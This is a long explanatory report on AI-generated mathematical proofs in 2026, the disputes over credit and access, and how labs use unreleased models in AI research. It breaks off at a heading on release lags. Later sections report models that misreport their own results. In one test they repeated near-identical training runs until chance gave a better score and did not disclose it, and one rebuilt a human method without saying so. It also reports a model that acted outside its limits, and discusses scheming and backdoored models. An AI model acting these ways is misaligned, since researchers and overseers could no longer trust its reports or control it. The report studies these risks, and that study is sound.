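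Three months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, proved the full hypothesis while working with Claude. Outsiders who judged Anthropic's models by the August failure would have badly underestimated them by November. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Alpöge released millions of lines of Lean code and said the proof filled more than 250,000 pages, which would take nearly seven years to read at 100 pages a day.

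According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), Alpöge posted the code on his own website instead of writing a conventional paper. Nobody can read the proof from beginning to end, so it depends on Lean far more than the unit distance proof did. Experts can still read the statement, and a mistake in the formal version should be fairly easy to spot because the hypothesis is short and mathematicians have studied its definitions for over a century.

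The human contribution is harder to judge. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) describes Claude as a tool that helped Alpöge, who wrote only that he had found the proof "working with Claude". Harrison Dupré's article does not say which version of Claude he used or how much using it cost. The proof is therefore weaker evidence about unreleased models than OpenAI's results, although it is at least as important for mathematics.

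The invariant subspace proof is easier to attribute, because Anthropic credited the argument to an internal Claude research model when it released the proof on 2 December. An operator is a rule that sends each point of a space to a point in the same space while respecting addition and scaling. A rotation in three dimensions, for example, leaves its axis in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved operator on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, leaves some smaller part of the space in place in this sense. Claude constructed a well-behaved operator that leaves no such part in place, so the answer is no.

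*5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) reports that this proof is only five pages long, so specialists can read all of it. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild that passed checks by three different kernels.

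The auditors also checked that the formal statement was about the right kind of space, which Lean could not do. Mathematicians already knew of similar operators on Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles. If the code had defined the wrong kind of space, Lean would have accepted a proof of a result known for years. The auditors traced every definition in the statement and confirmed that it was about Hilbert spaces.

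### What the proofs establish about the models

A correct proof of an open problem shows that a lab's system could solve that problem at least once, on or before a known date. This gives a minimum for the model's ability, though the lab may have something stronger. The evidence doesn't depend on a benchmark that may have leaked into the training data or on a score that nobody else can reproduce. Together, the results show very rapid progress. In February OpenAI was confident of about half of its First Proof answers and wrong about at least one more. Ten months later its internal models had answered questions that generations of specialists had been unable to answer.

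The models' reliability is much less clear. OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem in September and announced a solution to only one, but this was not a fair test because it moved agents away from the others early. A fair test would require fixing the problems, prompts and computing budget in advance and reporting every attempt. First Proof fixed the problems, but OpenAI's staff chose among attempts and gave advice along the way.

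The results are also better evidence about whole systems than about individual models. Most of the October papers took one prompt to one agent, while the Navier–Stokes result took 10,000 agents and several rounds of direction from mathematicians. Someone with access to the same model may still need the same computing power, and people who can recognise a promising partial result, to do the same work.

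Mathematical results may also make these models look more capable than they are in other fields. A computer can check a formal proof, so mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well, and a system can discard failed attempts before anyone sees them. OpenAI argues that the ability to keep a long argument coherent will also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. That is plausible, but a biologist with a new hypothesis usually has to run an experiment, which may take months and give an ambiguous answer. The proofs do not show how well the same models would do in those fields.

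## Disputes over credit, checking and access

Many mathematicians who accepted the proofs of 2026 still objected to how the labs had produced and published them. They complained about missing credit, papers that others would have to work out, and models that nobody outside the labs could use.

### Credit for earlier ideas

When OpenAI announced its ten results in August, it said that the main result on each problem had not advanced for at least a decade. Within a week, specialists had found recent work behind two of them, as Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

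One disputed result concerned packing spheres in many dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said the proof depends on an argument that he and a collaborator had published in 2016 and that OpenAI's paper presented as its own. He called the pattern systematic and said it pointed to research misconduct.

The other was the proof that non-sofic groups exist. Its key step combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper, both co-written by Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned by the result at first, but found it less novel once he read it as closely as he would a colleague's paper. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the ideas in the paper, and he blamed the company's publicity instead. Thom called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

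OpenAI changed the wording of its announcement, and in October it promised better citations in future releases. The new wording largely addresses Fournier-Facio's objection to the claim that the field had been stuck. It doesn't address Miller's objection, which is to the proof itself. Miller also believes the omission was deliberate, but there is little public evidence for that. A language model learns from an enormous number of papers without a record of where each idea came from, so it can reuse someone's argument without anyone at the lab noticing. But a lab should search the literature before announcing a breakthrough, and its own models could do much of the searching.

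The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof was more serious because it concerned unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working with Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later proved the Riemann hypothesis, on closely related problems. Axios reports that Buckmaster publicly asked whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it learned about from their work, and whether private material from the coding agent Codex could have contributed. He also alleged that an OpenAI researcher had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because he worked for a competitor.

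OpenAI said it had not looked at either man's user data while pursuing the proof. It thought their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but could not rule out that anonymised data had done so. By default, the company does not train on business customers' conversations, and people with personal accounts can opt out. Altman wrote that the other approach, which OpenAI could now see, appeared to be different from its own. He admitted that the company had started pursuing the proof because of rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the $1 million prize.

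The most useful part of OpenAI's answer is its claim that the two approaches differ, because specialists can check that by comparing them. Nobody outside the company can check the part about data. Even if no data helped OpenAI, the rumour could have. Someone who hears that a famous problem has been solved knows that an attempt is worth the money, and OpenAI could spend millions of dollars on one within days. A mathematician who uses a lab's tools for unpublished work now has to consider that the lab may also be a competitor.

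### Papers that nobody understands yet

Mathematicians normally expect a paper's authors to understand its argument, to have checked it themselves and to answer questions about it. If a model wrote the paper, there may be nobody to ask. A Lean check can confirm that the theorem is true, but a reader still has to work out why the proof works and what else the idea could be used for.

The release of 6 October made the number of manuscripts a problem. A specialist who needed only a week to read each one properly would take about 14 years to read all 722.

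OpenAI withdrew its three faulty manuscripts in less than a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is quick by the standards of academic journals, but it also means that readers found within hours errors that OpenAI had missed before publishing. Errors found that soon are usually the easy ones to spot. Constantin reports that one mathematician who had worked on Navier–Stokes doubted that anyone had properly checked all the results.

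Formal proofs reduce this work but don't eliminate it. Pearl (2026) notes in *OpenAI Trumpet’s 3 More Math and Science Results* that people who examined the Navier–Stokes files became concerned that the Lean version covered a weaker statement than the one OpenAI had first written.

Some mathematicians rejected the whole exercise. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM 2026) pointed out that mathematicians had not asked for the work, described the release as "a demonstration of power" and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. In response to milder critics, OpenAI promised to correct errors quickly, keep every earlier version public and pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes to study the major results.

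### A two-tier system

The complaint about access is that staff at a few companies can now do mathematics that nobody else can. First Proof, a February challenge with ten research problems, gave an early measure of the gap. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the best public models proved two when the organisers tested them beforehand. During the week of the challenge, amateurs and professionals built networks of models that checked one another's work, and together they solved one more. OpenAI's unreleased model probably solved at least five, though with some help from the company's staff.

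Constantin quotes a warning from mathematicians who advise OpenAI that research on private models could create a "two-tier system" in which the labs outpace everyone else. Scholarly Futures' *Frontier models, transparency and trust* makes a similar point about the advantage of working at an AI company, but adds that research in private laboratories is not new, citing Bell Labs. The comparison is only partly fair. Bell Labs had equipment that no university could afford, but mathematicians elsewhere could compete with its mathematicians using a pencil and a good library. It is no longer obvious that mathematicians can compete without access to the AI companies' private models.

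OpenAI replies that it wants to give scientists these abilities and is working on a responsible release of the model behind the October papers. It says it has to keep testing internal models on mathematics to develop better tools for scientists. By the end of August, OpenAI was offering 100,000 academic researchers free access to the most advanced models in ChatGPT. It raised the number to 200,000 on 16 November, according to its news page, *Science*.

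Free access will help people who could not afford a subscription, especially students and researchers in poorer countries. The offer covers only the models in ChatGPT, so it does not close the gap between public and private models. Its value to a mathematician depends on how long OpenAI waits before releasing each new model. The wait for the model behind the August results was bearable, at about five weeks. Computing power is a separate obstacle. A mathematician with the right model could run it for the few hours that a typical October paper required, but very few could run 10,000 agents for days, as OpenAI did for Navier–Stokes.

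### The Advisory Group and its guidelines

These complaints led to a formal channel between mathematicians and the labs. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians endorsed a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, and OpenAI responded by approaching several of them about an external advisory board. They persuaded OpenAI to accept an independent body instead and invited others to join. The new body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), announced itself on 21 September 2026. It is hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton. Its nine members include Edward Witten, Melanie Matchett Wood and Timothy Gowers, who had helped to check OpenAI's unit distance proof.

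AGMAI says its members take no payment, publish their recommendations and will advise any AI company whose models are likely to matter to mathematics. They have no power over what a company does. Hairer (2026), a member, adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that nobody else takes part in their discussions and that they have signed nothing to limit what they say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. The confidentiality exception could matter, since members may know about results they cannot discuss. Otherwise, these are good terms for a group that began with a company's invitation.

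Hairer expected the labs to ignore the group when it suited them and to use its name in their publicity. He joined anyway, partly because he thought mathematicians who refused to explain how to publish properly could hardly complain about the results. He also thought a refusal would let OpenAI portray them as out of touch. Jérôme Buzzi, commenting on the post, doubted that the companies needed the advice. He wrote that they could easily have hired academics to teach them academic standards if they had been at all interested.

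On the day OpenAI announced the group, it disclosed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the Navier–Stokes model had also solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The group's urgent first job was to advise the company on how to release the solutions. AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received over 600 replies. Eight days later it published guidelines.

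AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins with a request that labs stop testing advanced mathematical problems on private models. The rest is advice for labs that continue. AGMAI reports that a clear plurality of respondents supported the recommendations, which is not necessarily a majority. Respondents were self-selected, and the survey asked about OpenAI's particular situation, so it is a rough guide to what mathematicians think.

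If a mathematician fully understands a result, the group wants the usual procedure of a preprint, journal submission and talks. If no person understands it, the group wants more documentation. The lab should search the literature and cite earlier ideas, even if its model found them independently. It should also have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper. Every result should come with the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. The lab should formalize proofs as far as possible and say which ones it has not formalized.

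For a large batch, AGMAI also wants to know how the lab chose the problems and how many similarly difficult ones the model failed to solve. OpenAI had left out the failures in August. The papers should go into scholarly repositories that no AI lab controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of every change.

Labs should pay for people to understand the results, but existing non-profit institutions should decide who gets the money, because a lab that chose the recipients could favour friendly researchers or topics that make its models look good. According to Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, the money could go to fellowships and conferences, and the group also calls for fair access to the technology. Capucci (2026), who liked the guidelines, concluded from them that labs would help mathematics more by giving every mathematician equal access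 to frontier models than by solving problems themselves.

### The October release against the guidelines

OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts a week after the guidelines appeared and said it had drawn on the guidelines. Its announcement and Constantin's account of the repository show how closely it followed each guideline.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did on 6 October | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
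| No testing of advanced problems on private models | Said it was important to continue | Not met |
| Release of existing results as soon as possible | Published 15 days after disclosing that it had more than 100 solutions | Met |
| Name of the model | Identified it only as the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof | Partly met |
| Prompts | Said that nearly every paper came from one prompt, but listed no prompts among the published material | Not met |
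| Summary of the reasoning for each result | Published ten summaries for 372 families of results | Partly met |
| Time taken | Gave computing use in hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which is not the time the model took | Partly met |
| Estimated cost | Gave the same measure of computing, but no sum of money | Partly met |
| Failed attempts and choice of problems | Reported about 4,000 problems in total, without counting failures of comparable difficulty | Partly met |
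| Repository outside the lab's control | Used its own GitHub repository, with a record of revisions, and said it was exploring alternatives | Partly met |
| Citations and conventional writing | Gave each paper a citation block and promised better citations and explanations next time | Partly met |
| Formal proofs, with any gaps stated | Published Lean versions of many proofs and warned that the others might have problems | Partly met |
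| Funding for understanding, through non-profits | Promised to fund events, with details to follow | Partly met |

OpenAI had only a week to prepare hundreds of papers, so it could reasonably leave some of this for later, such as moving to an outside repository or arranging grants. But it must already have had the prompts and could have uploaded them at once. They would have been particularly useful, because a result obtained with only the prompt "prove or disprove this conjecture" is much stronger evidence of a model's ability than one obtained with a prompt that suggests a method.

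OpenAI may have published so few reasoning summaries to guard against distillation, but that would not explain the lack of detail about failures. If a model tried 300 hard problems in number theory and solved 20, for example, mathematicians would learn a great deal about its reliability from those numbers, and a rival would gain little.

AHM thought OpenAI had ignored the central premise of the guidelines by continuing to test private models. OpenAI had refused the guidelines' first request, but AGMAI had expected that and written most of its advice for labs that refused. AGMAI's members called the release "the beginning, not the completion". That is about right, since OpenAI had started to follow most of the guidelines but had fully followed very few.

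### Letting outside experts guide a release

On 26 October OpenAI tried a different approach with three new results. The first proved a conjecture about how waves spread out, which also settled the Kakeya conjecture, a famous question in geometry. The second disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long any program must take to solve certain logic puzzles. The third concerned the mathematical foundations of particle physics.

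OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that scientists would have to turn into understanding. The company asked outside experts to be "shepherds", who would organise groups to study each result and advise on its release. The three groups each recommended a different strategy. OpenAI put the paper on the Exponential Time Hypothesis on GitHub, while the physicists decided to hold back the model's text and write up the work themselves.

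This improved both credit and checking. The model had built on the research of many of the shepherds, so they were likely to recognise borrowed ideas. OpenAI also said it did not want academic credit for its internal models' discoveries. A paper by physicists who understand the argument will probably be far more useful to other physicists than hundreds of pages from a model.

This arrangement was worse for access, because a few people chosen by OpenAI could read a result before their colleagues. Pearl reports that OpenAI acknowledged this "asymmetry of information". A young researcher in the right group could get months ahead of an equally good one at another university. AGMAI objected within a day. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on Mastodon, the group expressed respect for the scientists involved but asked that everyone get the same access. OpenAI had said it was waiting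 for the Lean versions, but by its own account they were complete, so AGMAI saw no scientific reason for further delay.

An easy compromise is to publish the raw text at once and still pay a group to write the good version. The group would lose its head start, which might make some experts less willing to do the work. Funding and recognition for explaining a result would be a better reward than early access, though university departments have not traditionally valued explanation very highly.

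### How mathematicians are adapting

Mathematicians began discussing new rules before most of these results existed. Sixteen academics wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* after a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. Wadham College's *The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics is published* (2026) announced it in June. Thousands of mathematicians have signed it, according to Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever*.

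The London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* mainly advises researchers to disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for their results. It also raises concerns about credit for results from private models. Scientific American reports two further concerns: AI proofs can contain subtle errors and so need stricter checking, and companies may choose questions that show off their models instead of questions that lead to new ideas. To address the second, the declaration proposes independent funding, so that mathematicians keep some say in where the field goes.

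Rodrigo Ochigame of Leiden University told Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* that disclosure may be the easiest recommendation to carry out. But a code of conduct for mathematicians has little influence over a company that doesn't need a university post or a journal's approval. profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, agrees with most of the declaration's values but thinks the recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics. The distinction between values and culture is useful because mathematicians need people to understand proofs, but may not need those people to have found the proofs or to publish them in the form journals use now.

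Young mathematicians have the most to lose, because they get jobs by proving new theorems. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) sets out proposals from 32 people from universities, government and industry who met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. They want academic rewards to reflect the changing value of different kinds of work, and they want more money and training for students and early-career researchers. They also favour lasting partnerships with industry, guided by mathematicians, whereas AHM wants mathematicians to walk away from such partnerships.

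### Publishing early or waiting for the model

A lab could answer the complaint about access by keeping its results private until it releases the model that produced them. Everyone could then repeat the work or try the model on related problems from the day the results are published. Doctoral students would be less likely to have their thesis problems solved by a tool they had no chance to use. Labs would also lose some of the publicity that gives them a reason to pick famous problems.

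The delay would do harm, though. Mathematicians spent decades trying to prove Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which was false, and every month of secrecy would have wasted more of their time. They also built on the disproof within months. A lab's staff would know the answers to questions others were still working on, which would make the two-tier system worse. If an outsider then proved a theorem that a lab had already kept secret for six months, the dispute over credit could easily be more bitter than the one over Navier–Stokes.

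The case for waiting also depends on the model becoming public soon. Anthropic has paused its general releases without giving an end date, so such a rule could have kept its five-page answer to the invariant subspace problem secret indefinitely. A mathematical proof is usually safe to publish even when the model that wrote it is not safe to release, though attacks on encryption are an exception.

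AGMAI would prefer labs not to run these tests on private models at all, but once a result exists, it wants the lab to publish it as soon as possible. These two positions are more consistent than they may look. The worst option is probably the one OpenAI took between 21 September and 6 October, when it had announced that it had solved more than 100 problems but had not released the solutions, because anyone working on a well-known problem had to wonder whether to carry on.

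TechRadar's *Sam Altman defends OpenAI's science blitz* reports that Altman refused to slow the releases, although academics had compared them to a "giant bomb". He is right not to withhold finished results, but they should be published with prompts, failures and proper citations. A lab could include all of these for a tiny fraction of what it spends on computing. It could also release the model within weeks where that is safe, or let university mathematicians apply for earlier access. Early publication on these terms would serve mathematics better than waiting, except for young researchers competing with the labs to prove the same theorems, who would still need another way to show their ability.

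## How labs use unreleased models in their own work

The gap in access that mathematicians complained about also exists in AI research, where labs use their newest models largely to build the next ones. This use is harder for outsiders to judge than a proof is, because most of the evidence comes from the labs.

### What the models do

The fullest account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. The company's engineers now mostly describe what they want, and Claude writes the code, runs it and fixes what goes wrong. Another copy of Claude then checks the code for bugs before it goes into use. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. According to Acharya and Delaney, Google trained a coding assistant called Gemini for Google on private data and keeps it for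 its own staff.

Models also help keep training running. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines. Claude tried one setting at a time and found the cause, an obscure debugging option, in about two hours. Anthropic says the same work would normally take two or three days.

Some models can run whole series of experiments. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how slow the original program was, so it doesn't mean Anthropic can train its large models 52 times faster.

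Labs also use models to produce training data. A model writes problems, solutions or sample conversations, and the lab discards the bad ones and uses the rest to train another model. A strong model can also score a weaker one's answers during training, which would otherwise take many paid human raters. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that OpenAI left this out of its 81-page system card.

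Finally, labs use models to test other models. A model can write test questions, play the part of a user and grade the answers. Anthropic has Claude judge whether coding sessions with Claude succeeded, and by that measure the success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A grader may overlook the same mistakes as a model from its own family, so the trend is more believable than the exact rate.

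Staff do much of this work with models that customers can also use, and Anthropic's overall figures do not separate use of those models from use of unreleased ones. But its employees had been using Mythos Preview, which was never released to the public, since February. People still choose the research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body.

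### The feedback loop and where it can stall

When a lab gives its researchers a better model, they can write and debug experiments faster, so they test more ideas each month. Most ideas fail, but a few let the lab train an equally good model with less computing power. Anthropic has called these improvements compute multipliers, since halving the computing power required has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. The lab uses the successful ideas in its next large training run and gives the resulting model to its researchers, who repeat the process with its help.

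How much each round gains depends on computing power as well as labour, because researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has proposed a simple formula for this, in which the pace of progress in methods is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. The table gives the results for a few cases, all relative to a lab without AI help.

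| Research labour | Research compute | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | unchanged | 1.5 times |
| 3.5 times | unchanged | 2 times |
| 10 times | unchanged | 3.5 times |
| 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

The exponents are rough guesses, but if a lab speeds up its researchers without buying more chips, experiments will start to wait for computing time.

Some experiments are also slow no matter how many chips a lab has. An idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and pretraining a large model takes weeks or months. Even if an agent writes the code in a minute, the lab still has to wait for the result. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) lists training time and computing power among the things that could slow the loop.

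Human judgement is another limit. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and a model reduces that to nothing, the researcher can finish at most twice as much work, because the other half takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, since its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, and they have far more new ideas than they can pursue.

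New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In Eth and Davidson's analysis, each round of the loop can be faster than the last, even without more chips, if the quality of AI software more than doubles each time total research effort doubles. If quality less than doubles, the loop gradually slows down unless the lab adds computing power.

### Productivity figures

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024, so the change is real, but Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

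Lines of code are a poor measure of research. A model may use 200 lines for something a person would write in 100. People also ask models for small tools they would never have bothered to write themselves, and these count as much as an equally long program that improves training. A researcher who spends a day working out that an expensive experiment would fail has done something valuable without adding any code.

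Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated how much the increase in lines of code had raised researchers' productivity. He assumed that coding had taken half of a researcher's time and that AI had not sped up the other half. Under a standard economic formula, each researcher would then be √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The figure falls to roughly 2 if AI code is wordier and AI helps least with the most important code. Kwa's best estimate was about 2.5. Under Greenblatt's formula, even a 2.8-fold gain per researcher would make progress only about 1.8 times as fast.

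Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. People often misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The trial used much weaker models, so it is poor evidence of how useful AI is now, but it is a good reason to distrust self-reports. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

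The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because its researchers saw internal data on unreleased models. They spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR accepts no payment for such work, although labs give it free use of their models.

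The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other labs' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to take METR's word for much of the case that AI caused the acceleration.

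If METR is right, AI must be speeding up individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that researchers would have to work four to nine times faster to double the overall pace, since progress depends on more than labour. She puts the current speedup at perhaps tenfold, because faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

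In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that a lab with faster researchers has a strong incentive to give them more chips. When he includes the growth in research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. The objection is strong because Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. Growth in compute could also explain how Kwa's and METR's estimates can both be roughly right. As the last row of the table shows, researchers need to be only twice as productive to double the pace if their computing power doubles too.

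### Whether models can do research on their own

In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI's goal was to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, meaning a system that can carry out large research projects by itself. Two tests in 2026 suggest that the public models of that summer were far from able to do this.

Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which people had recently published. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper or had internet access. Each got 3,000 GPU hours to develop its method, from the first idea to the final experiments.

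GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) puts the figure at 35% on a generous reading, but notes that its method made training much slower and that the model seems to have copied older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Their reasoning identified this as misleading, but Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them at all. A researcher using either model would have to check everything it reported, losing some of the time saved.

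Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human researchers' method, without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Models that had apparently learned the method in training still could not match the original result, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

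Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent on research that has no single score to improve. They gave the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when data in tables has changed. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

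The agent did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In both cases, the agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. It had other AI systems review its drafts dozens of times, and its own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agent responded by adding caveats to its findings when it should have tried a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

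Anthropic had reported a much better result in April, when it had a group of Claude agents study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always measure their progress. Their result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

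The difference suggests that models are already very good at research with a clear score but still poor at deciding what is worth doing. Another Anthropic test supports this. The company found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and it asked Mythos Preview what to do next in each case. A second Claude model, which was shown how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. For the 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

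These tests are small. Epoch AI used one human discovery for comparison, and Kirgis and colleagues used two papers. The papers' authors knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Both tests also used public models that already have successors, so the labs' internal models may do considerably better. The poor results don't contradict METR's, because a model that fails when left alone for six days can still save a lot of time for a researcher who corrects it every hour.

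### Theft, unreliable models and a hidden advantage

A model that speeds up research is worth stealing, especially before its release. Acharya and Delaney point out that a country that steals models only after their release will always be months behind, while one that steals them straight after training can catch up at once. They cite a security scale from the research institute RAND that runs from level 1, which deters hobbyists, to level 5, which can stop the most capable attackers. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level 2.

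Labs have had breaches, though less serious than those Acharya and Delaney fear. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned about the design of its models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. In Acharya and Delaney's account, neither breach involved stolen weights. They doubt that competition will lead labs to protect themselves well enough, because strict security slows research. A lab that fixes a flaw in widely used free software also protects its rivals, which is the problem Nelson described in 1959.

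Stix and colleagues worry more about the internal model itself, which may have fewer safeguards than a public one. They are particularly concerned about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. A scheming model used for research could gather resources and influence later models while appearing to do its job. Acharya and Delaney add that an outsider could cause similar harm through sabotage. In 2024 researchers trained models that passed every safety test and misbehaved only when given a particular trigger.

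Models can cause trouble in research even without a secret plan. Epoch AI's test shows a milder form of the problem, in which models present lucky results as real improvements. A lab that relied on such results to design its next large training run could waste months of computing or build a fault into the new model.

Both reports also warn that a lab could gain an advantage outsiders cannot see. A lab has little reason to sell rivals a tool that would speed up their research too. If it keeps the tool, its lead helps it build an even better one. Stix and colleagues fear that a company could gain enough power this way to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed.

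Labs have a strong commercial reason to keep selling models, because customers pay for much of the research. But a lab could sell its second-best model and keep the best for itself. Outsiders could hardly tell this from its revenue, and they can only estimate how far ahead its best model is. Stix and colleagues want labs to test for scheming before staff begin using a model, restrict who can use it and for what, and share the results with government agencies. Some laws now require labs to report on internal use.

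The best reply to these worries is that a lab needs to use a model internally to find its faults before the public does. In 2026, for example, OpenAI suspended staff access to an unreleased model after the model acted outside its limits. Acharya and Delaney agree that months of internal testing are good, and suggest using the time before release as an "adaptation buffer" in which society can prepare. Anthropic later did something similar by giving selected partners access to Mythos Preview, which found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in the first weeks.

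This reply is less convincing when the model is used to help build its successor, because a fault in a research agent can affect every later model, while one in an internal chatbot may only annoy a few employees. A lab can reduce the danger by testing a model before its staff rely on it, as Anthropic did with its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview and plans to do with Amodei's 14-day wait. Neither is long enough to reveal a fault that appears only over months of research. The lab would also need people to repeat the most important experiments independently, and it may be reluctant because this would slow the research the model was meant to speed up.

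## Estimating undisclosed capabilities from public evidence

When a lab keeps its best research model private, outsiders cannot directly measure the advantage this gives the lab. They have to estimate it from what the lab publishes, when it releases models, what it spends and what its staff inadvertently reveal. Each kind of evidence can mislead in a different way, so an estimate is more credible when several kinds independently support it.

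### Results and silence

A result that outsiders can check, such as a mathematical proof, sets a minimum for what a lab can do. The lab's actual ability is nearly always higher, and the lab chooses which abilities to show. OpenAI has published hundreds of proofs from internal models but far less about how well those models plan laboratory experiments, so an outsider could easily assume that the models can do only mathematics.

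A lab's silence can be weak evidence that its model lacks a capability, but it isn't proof. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the model can do something remarkable. Silence should lower your estimate to about 9% if the lab would announce such a capability nine times out of ten, but only to about 47% if the lab would announce it one time in ten.

OpenAI announces mathematical results quickly, so if it hasn't announced a proof of a famous conjecture, it probably doesn't have one. Its silence about attacks on encryption was very weak evidence that it had none, because it had good reason to keep them secret.

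### Release lags

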